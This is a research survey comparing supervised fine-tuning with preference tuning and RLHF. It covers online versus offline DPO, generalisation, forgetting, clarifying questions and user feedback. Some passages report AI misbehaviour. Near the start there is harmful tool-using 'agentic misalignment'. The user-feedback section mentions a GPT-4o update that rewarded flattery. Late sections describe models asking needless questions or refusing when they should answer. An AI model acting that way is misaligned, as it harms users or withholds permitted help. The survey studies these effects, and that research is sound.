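Written principles may help most by showing a model which rules its demonstrations illustrate. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Two models fine-tuned on identical demonstrations could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. A demonstration fits many possible rules, and the documents made the model more likely to learn some of those rules than others.

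On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers report a related result for agentic misalignment, which is harmful behaviour by a model using tools to carry out a task. In their tests, SFT on a small set of conversations where the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced the rate of this behaviour to zero, although none of the conversations involved tools. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

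The best stage for such training is less clear. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that models followed a constitution better, and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, when their data included the relevant texts from the start of pretraining. Adding the texts only in a later stage before fine-tuning had little effect, whereas Li and colleagues got substantial changes by adding documents at about that stage.

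None of these experiments compares SFT on written principles with preference tuning on the same principles, using the same starting model and amount of data. Researchers often use both in sequence. For example, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trains a model on documents about a constitution, then uses SFT on answers that a model wrote with the constitution in its prompt. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model checks each new answer against the constitution and supplies the reward.

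## Does the gain come from the rankings or from training on the model's own outputs?

DPO on stored pairs and RLHF both learn from rankings, but RLHF also trains the model on its own new answers. If that extra training helps, part of RLHF's advantage comes from it and not from the rankings.

### Why fresh outputs should not help

A reward model's only information about raters comes from their comparisons, so its scores for new answers can't contain more information about raters than the comparisons do, and may contain less. Swamy and colleagues trace this to the data processing inequality, the information theory result that processing data cannot add information about its source. DPO trains on the comparisons directly, so it should do at least as well as RLHF.

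Their proof that the two methods can produce the same model makes this intuition exact. If a separate reward model can represent exactly the same scoring rules as DPO's own expression for the reward, β log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)], both methods learn the same rule, r, from the same comparisons. Putting that rule into the exact solution for RLHF makes the reference model, q, cancel out:

p_RLHF(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ∝ q(y | x) · p_DPO(y | x) / q(y | x) = p_DPO(y | x)

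In the example of the two beach summaries, a one-point gap in reward raised A's share from 20% to about 40% under RLHF with β = 1. DPO trains the model directly to that share, because it is the only one at which DPO's formula for the reward gives a one-point gap.

Besides perfect optimisation, the proof assumes that the best model is among those that training can reach. Real training meets neither condition exactly.

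Methods like DITTO pair a person's demonstrations with the model's own answers. Swamy and colleagues proved that, with a linear loss and freshly sampled answers, the average update from this pairing is the same as that of SFT. The part of the update that lowers the probability of the model's own samples averages to zero, because the probabilities add up to one. DITTO uses a logistic loss and reuses older answers, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the result suggests that DITTO's gain over SFT depends on these details, and not just on adding the model's own answers.

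### One set of comparisons, used in two ways

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on OpenAI's human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained one copy of each model with ordinary offline DPO on about 93,000 comparisons.

For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The SFT model then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The settings and number of training steps were the same, so only the training pairs differed. The researchers had also tuned offline DPO until it did much better than in earlier papers.

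GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons.

Another result is even harder to reconcile with the theorem. The researchers gave the finished offline DPO model a round of online DPO, using a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and it improved again without any new human data. It also scored better on the training objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, so the gain isn't just an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge. Offline DPO had evidently failed to extract some of the information in the comparisons.

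This was a mild form of online training. The researchers sampled answers from the starting model once and did not collect new ones as it changed, so even one batch of the model's own outputs can be enough to help.

### Answers that match the current model

A model may learn more from the answers it would currently give than from a fixed set. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) came to this view by ruling out alternatives in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on four public sets of comparisons and used it in place of human raters to relabel the data and judge the results. They trained smaller models with the same loss, either offline on the fixed data or online on the models' own answers. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave higher win rates, and the best online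 models beat the best offline ones on all four datasets.

Another possible explanation for the gain was that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the researchers saved every pair that an online run had produced and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Training on them in random order worked little better than using ordinary offline data on three of the four datasets. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers only need to come from a roughly current version of the model.

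Training offline on better answers didn't eliminate the gap either. An SFT model improved only slightly when trained offline on pairs from the finished online model, whose answers were much better than its own. Offline training worked better on pairs sampled from the SFT model itself.

Offline training did make models better at picking the better answer in stored pairs. The offline models were right 60% to 70% of the time, and the online models about half the time or less. Yet the online models wrote better answers, so learning to compare existing answers apparently does little to help a model write good ones.

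Swamy and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain why the new answers would help. A reward model trained on the old comparisons labels those answers, so it isn't clear why the language model should learn anything from them.

### Drift towards answers that no rater has seen

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe one way that training on the model's own outputs could help. Offline training uses only stored answers, so it can't detect when the model starts to favour answers outside the dataset. Online training samples the model's current answers, so the KL penalty can discourage this drift. They also proved that offline methods need comparisons that cover more of the possible answers than online methods do.

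A small example from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, shows how bad the drift can be. There are three possible answers, and the reference model never gives the third. Raters prefer the first to the second. DPO can minimise its loss with these probabilities:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| RLHF with PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

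A model trained with DPO has learned that the first answer is better than the second, but 90% of the time it gives the third, which no rater has seen. PPO can't do this, because its KL penalty rules out any answer that, like the third, has zero probability under the reference model.

Drift probably accounts for only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues note that giving DPO a KL penalty on fresh samples doesn't fully close it. SimPO, which has no reference model, also does well on several benchmarks. And in Swamy and colleagues' own experiment, the offline and online runs penalised drift in the same way.

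Xu and colleagues also argue that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues used the same optimiser for online and offline training, which rules out one version of this explanation. In another version, redundant samples make the solution easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. If so, adding more samples should improve the results. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding new prompts, but the win rate barely rose.

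### Rare good answers

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh outputs matter by comparing methods on small artificial problems and on language models, including ones built from AlpacaFarm's data. Fresh outputs helped most when the starting model seldom gave the highest-reward answers.

Sampling new outputs after each round of training can make the next round more productive. Suppose the model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time. A batch of 25 samples then has a 22% chance of containing at least one. If training on these samples raises the model's rate to 5%, the chance for the next batch rises to 72%. A batch of 25 from a dataset collected at the start would still have a 22% chance.

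Lowering the probability of bad answers, as DPO does, helped further. Tajwar and colleagues attribute both effects to how the methods shift probability among answers. Imitation pushes the model to cover every good answer in the data, while the other methods can quickly concentrate probability on a few. When the starting model already gave good answers often, imitating the preferred answers offline could work well enough.

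This may be why papers have disagreed about whether online training is worthwhile. But fresh samples help find rare good answers only if the reward model scores those answers highly, so this explanation depends on reward models scoring unfamiliar answers accurately.

Swamy and colleagues tested that by comparing three ways to score an answer, all trained on the same comparisons from the same SFT model: an ordinary reward model, a language model's log probability, and DPO's ratio to the reference model. The reward model was best at picking the best of n new summaries, and DPO's ratio was worst. The three also came in the same order on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so something other than unfamiliar answers must explain the reward model's advantage.

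The online advantage might also come from reward models learning better from varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. The researchers replaced those comparisons with pairs sampled only from the SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO. But a further online round starting from the offline DPO model still raised the win rate, so the advantage doesn't require a varied dataset.

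Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO lost its initial advantage when the stored pairs came from the model in training, a result that deserves more attention than they give it. Tang and colleagues likewise found that offline training worked better on such pairs. Much of the usual gap between online and offline training may exist because stored comparisons mostly involve answers that other models wrote.

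### Checking may be simpler to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on what each network has to learn. A reward model scores a finished summary, whereas a language model has to choose each word so that it fits the rest of the summary.

Suppose raters like summaries of the beach post that mention the poster's nerves. A reward model can learn to detect that mention, but a language model also has to fit it in at a suitable point in a summary of about 50 tokens. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so the model has to learn all of this from them.

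Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so the available comparisons may be enough to learn a simple reward well but not enough to determine every choice a good writer makes. The reward model adds no information to the comparisons, but it lets reinforcement learning search only among language models that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline training searches among all the language models that could fit the comparisons, including many that fit them by accident.

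In a best-of-n experiment, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. We would expect this if judging summaries is fairly simple.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage of online training will disappear when writing is no harder than checking. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases:

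- **Two-word summaries.** Such a short answer needs hardly any planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Online DPO then raised the win rate of the offline DPO model by about one percentage point at most.
- **Overlap with a reference.** The researchers ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share, in order, with a particular human-written summary. To check this, a reward model would have to know the human summary, and if it knew that, writing the best answer would be trivial. Online DPO brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO did raise the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

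These results are encouraging because the predictions could easily have failed, but other explanations could also account for them. A reward model probably can't learn to predict overlap with a text it hasn't seen, and a poor reward model would make online training useless under almost any explanation. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for improvement.

Nobody has directly measured how complex the two networks' tasks are. The explanation also implies that the gap will close with enough comparisons, but the gap stayed about constant up to the full size of OpenAI's dataset. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

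The explanations are partly compatible. Fresh outputs can reveal drift and make rare good answers more common, and both effects are more useful when it is easier to train a reward model to judge answers than to train a model to write good ones. In all of these explanations, the information about what people want comes from the rankings. Training on its own outputs helps the model use more of that information, including any mistakes the raters made.

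### New prompts and less varied answers

Win rates on familiar prompts don't measure all the effects of RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied how well models handled new kinds of prompt and how varied their answers were in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They compared SFT, best-of-n with 16 samples and RLHF with PPO, all based on LLaMA 7B. The reward models were trained on human comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the outputs.

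Best-of-n is a useful control because it applies the same rankings as RLHF without training the language model on its own outputs. On summaries, best-of-n performed best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. Performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods when the researchers switched from Reddit posts to news.

RLHF did best on general requests, for which the researchers used AlpacaFarm's models, but its advantage in carrying that performance over to unfamiliar requests was less consistent. On AlpacaEval, a set of requests from other sources, win rates against reference answers fell by about the same amount for SFT, RLHF and best-of-n. But in direct comparisons with SFT, RLHF and best-of-n both did about 3.5 percentage points better than they had on familiar requests. RLHF held up much better than SFT on the hardest test, in which each request contained several steps that often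 built on one another.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. By one measure, they contradicted one another about as often after RLHF as after SFT.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. With best-of-n, they were about as varied as with SFT, or more varied. Best-of-n also uses the reward model, so the reward model can't by itself explain the loss of variety. The reinforcement learning is the more likely cause.

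In theory, a higher KL penalty should preserve more of the variety in the SFT model's outputs, but when the researchers raised the penalty, both quality and variety fell. This suggests that in practice PPO can produce a model that differs noticeably from the exact solution to its objective.

Less variety does little harm if a user wants one good summary. It matters more for stories and brainstorming, and it can exclude answers that only a minority of people like.

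A similar pattern appears in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of models' answers much more than SFT did. Reinforcement learning improved the first attempt at a problem, but when the models had many attempts at each competition problem, the model trained this way solved fewer than the SFT model.

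### New rules for old tasks

Much of the recent debate about SFT and reinforcement learning concerns tasks like these, where a program checks the answers instead of people ranking them. Marking a new answer right or wrong adds information that no stored example contains, so the puzzle about reward models doesn't arise and it is less surprising that fresh outputs help. Experiments on these tasks can show what training on a model's own outputs does, but not how well rankings convey what people want.

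The most influential study is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions in training, but had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

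Other tests changed what the model saw after training. It trained on black cards and then played with red ones, or trained on routes in New York and then navigated in other cities. Each model started from the same SFT checkpoint and received either more SFT or reinforcement learning. In the tests of new rules, both methods used equal computation. The table gives scores under the new conditions.

| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
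|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game with images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More SFT made the model worse in every test, and reinforcement learning made it better. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is probably too large to come from a loss of spatial reasoning. A model trained only on answers that use compass directions may keep giving them when the prompt asks for "left" or "right", which would make nearly every step wrong.

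Reinforcement learning also benefited from the checker, which flagged failed attempts and let the model try again. Training raised the score under the new card rule by about 6 percentage points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

SFT was still necessary. Without it, the pretrained model gave long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't use, and reinforcement learning made no progress. Reinforcement learning also couldn't fix a model that had been given far too much SFT.

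### What training makes a model forget

Training on a new task can also damage a model's existing abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. The only reward was for correct answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at the same level of success on the new task.

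After reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. After supervised fine-tuning, they fell as the model improved at the new task, most sharply in the maths experiment.

The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image problem and 71% in the language models. Other measures, such as how far the parameters had moved, predicted forgetting much less well.

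Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small, even without an explicit KL penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by methods B and C 10% each, and gets it wrong the other half of the time. Reinforcement learning that keeps only correct answers can reach 60%, 20% and 20%, which keeps the three methods in their original proportions. The KL divergence is then log 2, or 0.69. If every demonstration uses method B, SFT will push the model towards B alone, which would also get every answer right but raises the divergence to log 10, or 2.3.

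To find out which part of reinforcement learning was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| Model's own fresh answers | SFT on its correct answers, repeatedly resampled: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

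This design separates the training objective from the source of the text more cleanly than most. Forgetting depended on whether the model learned from its own answers, and wrong answers made little difference. This doesn't contradict Tajwar and colleagues, whose finding that making bad answers less likely helps a model reach rare good ones isn't about forgetting.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can avoid this forgetting if it has the right data. In the toy problem, the researchers worked out which correct labels required the smallest change to the model. A model trained with SFT on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning.

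Some of this probably doesn't carry over to human rankings. The proof that reinforcement learning favors small changes assumes a reward of either zero or one, so the pressure to change stops once every answer is right. But a reward model trained on comparisons can nearly always give some other answer a higher score. In the InstructGPT project, plain RLHF harmed translation more than SFT did, despite a KL penalty.

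### SFT with as many answers

Several papers dispute that SFT generalises badly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind this view differed widely. For example, Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long chains of reasoning, and another well-known comparison trained only briefly. The paper also distinguishes keeping old abilities, which Shenfeld and colleagues measured, from gaining abilities that transfer to new tasks.

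*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorising to fixed prompts. If the rules never vary in training, a model can fit the training data without using them. With varied prompts and demonstrations that included the reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. This is consistent with the navigation result. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that handle images, but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

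The comparisons may also have given SFT too few answers per problem. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models on maths problems and tested them on twelve benchmarks outside maths. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well as reinforcement learning on maths, but worse on the other benchmarks.

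During reinforcement learning, however, the model had written eight answers to each problem. Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT more data:

- With about 39,000 answers, the number of correct ones that reinforcement learning had used, SFT came close to it on the benchmarks outside maths.
- With about 138,000, the total number including wrong answers, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning.

Adding some 98,000 wrong answers helped, and the researchers suggest this is because many of them contain correct steps. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings, along with evidence on both sides of the wider dispute.

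Some of the differences outside maths may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2%, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and one trained by SFT on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Guessing among the exam's ten options would score about 10%, so the SFT model had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored.

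The source of the answers mattered as well as their number. With one answer per problem, SFT transferred better when the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning than when they came from Qwen3-14B. With the full number of answers, the best mixture took 90% from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on that mixture beat reinforcement learning outside maths.

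These results weaken the claim that SFT merely memorises, but they don't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Hou and colleagues' best SFT model learned mostly from answers generated by another copy of the same model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. A program can guide that earlier training in maths, but for a summary or an email, developers would still need human rankings, or a model that stands in for them, to decide which answers are worth learning from.

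## Can rankings teach a model what a user meant but did not say?

Most of the experiments so far measured which answer a judge preferred. This tests intent only if the judge knows what the user wanted, and InstructGPT's raters had to guess that from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removed many of the cases where intent is hardest to infer.

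Guessing what a user meant can work well when nearly everyone who writes a prompt wants the same thing. The instructions for the final evaluation, for example, told raters to credit an answer to the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Guessing works less well when different users mean different things by the same words.

### Why a clarifying question loses

The same instructions told raters to credit a request for clarification if the prompt was "too confusing". But many ambiguous prompts don't look confusing. Suppose five people ask a model how long a football game is, and three mean soccer while two mean American football. The model could answer "90 minutes" or ask which sport they mean.

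Suppose five raters compare the two replies, and each reads the prompt as one of the five users meant it. Three see a correct answer next to a question that gives them no information, so they choose the answer. The other two see a wrong answer and choose the question. The answer wins 60% of the comparisons, which implies a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. If the reference model gave each reply half the time, RLHF with β at 1 would reduce the question's share to 40%. With β at 0.1, the share would fall below 2%.

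Judging the whole conversation reverses the result. If the users answer the model's question and the model then gives the right figure, all five get what they wanted, compared with three for the direct answer.

Asking also has a cost, because the user has to read and answer another message. Let p be the chance that a direct answer is right, p′ the chance that the answer after a question is right, and c the cost of the extra turn, measured on the same scale. Asking is worthwhile when

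p′ − p > c

Here the gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If 19 out of 20 users meant soccer, the gain would be only 0.05, and the question would mostly be a nuisance. For a request this simple, a reply that gives both figures would be even better, but covering both meanings is harder when someone wants an essay or a program.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning couldn't take any of this into account because each episode ended after one reply. If the model asked the user a question, it could not be rewarded for the answer that question made possible.

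### Do models check less after preference tuning?

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models check that they have understood. They took 300 conversations between people, in which one person was teaching, persuading or giving emotional support. At each of that person's turns, a model received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model replies as follow-up questions, clarifying questions, plain acknowledgements (such as "I see") or none of these.

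On average, the off-the-shelf models' replies were 77.5% less likely than human replies to contain one of these acts. To find the cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO and tested it on the emotional support conversations.

| Share of replies | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
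| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Acknowledgements became more common after DPO, so the frequencies don't show a general decline. But the researchers also measured whether the model used each act at the same points as the human supporters. This agreement didn't change consistently during SFT, but it fell as DPO went on, with an average correlation of −0.79 between training steps and agreement.

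The comparisons used for Mistral were synthetic, so they don't show how human feedback affects a model. However, the researchers found a similar decline in Llama 7B models trained on human feedback, where agreement fell by 39% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO.

One possible cause is that judges see a question as a less complete answer. That would fit the synthetic comparisons, in which only 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

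Telling a model to ask more questions only partly helps. With such a prompt, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its replies, 1.5 times as often as the human supporters, but it still often asked them at different points than the humans did.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of real conversations, including WildChat and Bing Chat. They found that models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

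### Ranking a question by the answer it leads to

If the problem is that replies are judged one at a time, rankings based on later turns as well should correct it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this on questions people had typed into Google. Several annotators had recorded answers to each question, and the researchers treated each distinct answer as what one user wanted.

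They proposed that human raters answer each clarifying question and see the model's next reply before judging. In the experiment, though, they used language models to simulate the users. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. A direct answer won ties, to discourage needless questions. In the football example, the question would beat "90 minutes" by five users to three, but if the model then gave two of the five a wrong figure, the two would tie at three and the direct answer would win.

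The researchers first used SFT to train models on clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then sampled six questions per prompt from each model and trained the models with DPO on different rankings of those six. One ranking came from a public reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Another was based on the answers that the questions led to. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the final answers matched what the users wanted.

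| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT to ask a question first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO on single-reply rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then DPO on rankings by final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking single replies helped one model and made little difference to the other two. Ranking by final answer improved on SFT by 5 to 7 points in all three models. So rankings can teach a model to find out what users mean, if the rankings depend on whether users get the answer they meant to ask for.

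The comparison somewhat favours the second ranking because that ranking used the recorded answers, which the public reward model never saw. The simulated users also knew the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Such hints may explain why scores rose even on unambiguous questions, which should have needed no clarification. Llama 2's score on these questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3.

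The models in the table either always asked or never did. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose when to ask, which proved harder. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly and scored 24.3. It would have scored 23.4 if it had asked equally often but at random, so it had learned much less about when to ask than about what to ask.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks. To score a reply, their method continues the conversation for a few turns, with GPT-4o mini playing a user who has a hidden goal. It then calculates

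reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The measure of task success depends on the goal, such as whether a program passes its tests. The middle term is a penalty of λ for each token the user has to read or write. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reply's score is the average over several simulated continuations.

One of their examples shows how much a reply's score can depend on how far ahead one looks. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens with NLTK, a Python library. Reply A gives a complete program, but it also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not ask for. Reply B asks which tokeniser the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge rating helpfulness preferred A. Both scored zero on task success, because A's program was wrong and B contained no program. When the researchers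 simulated two or three further turns, B scored much higher, because the user's answers led to a program that passed every test.

The researchers used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. SFT trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring replies, and offline DPO trained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies. PPO started from the SFT model, and online DPO started from the offline DPO model.

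| Method | Documents (BLEU) | Programs that pass | Maths answers correct | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Original model, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

SFT did little better than a prompt on the three tasks. Preference tuning, which used no rankings from people, added a few more points in most cases. The largest gains were in interactivity, but these are the least surprising because the reward included a model's rating of interactivity.

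In the final test, Wu and colleagues asked 201 crowdworkers to write a document with the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Each worker first noted some rough ideas on a topic, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the result. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% over the original model and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Of the workers who used CollabLLM, 56.9% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model.

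As in DITTO's user study, the raters knew what they had been trying to write. But Wu and colleagues didn't have them rate a model trained on single-reply rewards. The evidence that looking ahead caused the improvement comes from simulated conversations, where rewarding the immediate reply produced worse documents.

CollabLLM also sometimes asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a set of questions labelled as clear or ambiguous, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. One crowdworker complained of having to repeat information.

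*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a newer model. After training on tasks in which a simulated user held back some of the necessary details, the model began asking unnecessary questions in unrelated conversations. The developers reduced the problem by adding two penalties to the reward, one for padding such as needless follow-up questions and one for clarifying or refusing when the model should have answered. With conversation-level rewards, someone therefore still has to decide how much questioning users will put up with.

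### What users reveal themselves

Developers can learn from real users instead of simulating them. Users know what they meant, and they leave evidence of it when they rate, edit or complain about an answer.

A thumbs-up is the simplest signal, but it doesn't show what was good about the response or what would have been better. It can also reward flattery, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

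An edit carries more information, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes how developers can use it as either supervised data or a preference. SFT treats the edited text as a demonstration, while DPO treats it as the preferred answer and the model's original as the rejected one. Suppose a user corrects the date in an email but leaves a clumsy paragraph alone because she is in a hurry. The comparison is sound because the edited email is better than the original, but using that email as a demonstration also trains the model to reproduce the clumsy paragraph.

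Knowing why someone prefers an answer also helps. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked or disliked and explain why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, so each step produced a pair of answers that differed in one respect. Preference tuning on these pairs worked better than on ordinary rankings of two answers. The annotators were not the users, but a user's complaint can also point to a passage and explain what is wrong with it.

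*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such complaints into a training signal without any rater. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model says yes and then adds that water is wet, and the user complains. The method computes the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, with and without the complaint in view:

log p(token | prompt, complaint, earlier tokens) − log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

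Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% without the complaint and 5% with it. The difference in log probability is about −2.5, so training makes that continuation less likely. The probability of "YES" should barely change. A ranking of two complete answers can't locate the mistake in this way. The method relies on the model understanding the complaint, so it is unlikely to help where the model would misread the complaint as well as the request.

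Results from training on real conversations are mixed. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used people's past conversations and their comments on answers for reinforcement learning, and reports clear improvements for individual users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found gains on MT-Bench but none on a harder benchmark. In the same study, a strong model rewrote poor answers using the user's feedback, but the rewrites were not necessarily better than answers it wrote from scratch, so the feedback did not always add anything beyond what the stronger model could already supply.

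Users complain about some faults much more than others. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched sessions with AI agents for words that signal a correction, and found them in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. About 7,000 corrections concerned lost context, such as something the user had already explained. Another 2,100 concerned a wrong approach, and only 316 concerned invented facts. A rater who sees a single reply is likely to miss the first two kinds of fault. Invented facts may have been rare, or users may not have noticed them.

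Many users also leave without comment. According to *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), about 59% of the conversations in WildChat consist of a single exchange. Silence after an answer could mean that the user was satisfied or had given up.

### Tests of unstated preferences

Some benchmarks test directly whether a model acts on preferences that the current request leaves out. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, in which a user might say that she dislikes jazz and later, after unrelated conversation, ask what to do in New Orleans. With ten turns in between, most 2024 models respected such preferences less than 10% of the time.

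Those models often had the information but didn't use it. On restaurant questions, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91% and OpenAI's o1-preview's from 50% to 98%. The researchers then used SFT to train Mistral 7B on answers it had given with the reminder. On new topics, the trained model did better without the reminder than with any of the prompting methods they had tried. SFT was therefore enough to teach the model to consider preferences without being reminded, and it needed no human rankings. The experiment did not include a preference-tuned model for comparison.

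Preferences that users reveal only indirectly are harder for models to infer. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), models identified these preferences 48.9% of the time when they fitted a stereotype of the user and 33.0% of the time when they contradicted it. The models seem to fall back on the stereotype. General-purpose rankings could encourage this, since a reward model that has no information about who is asking can learn only what suits most people.

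*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, adds preferences that change. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. The model has to pick which of five replies she would now prefer, and one of the five usually suits her old preference.

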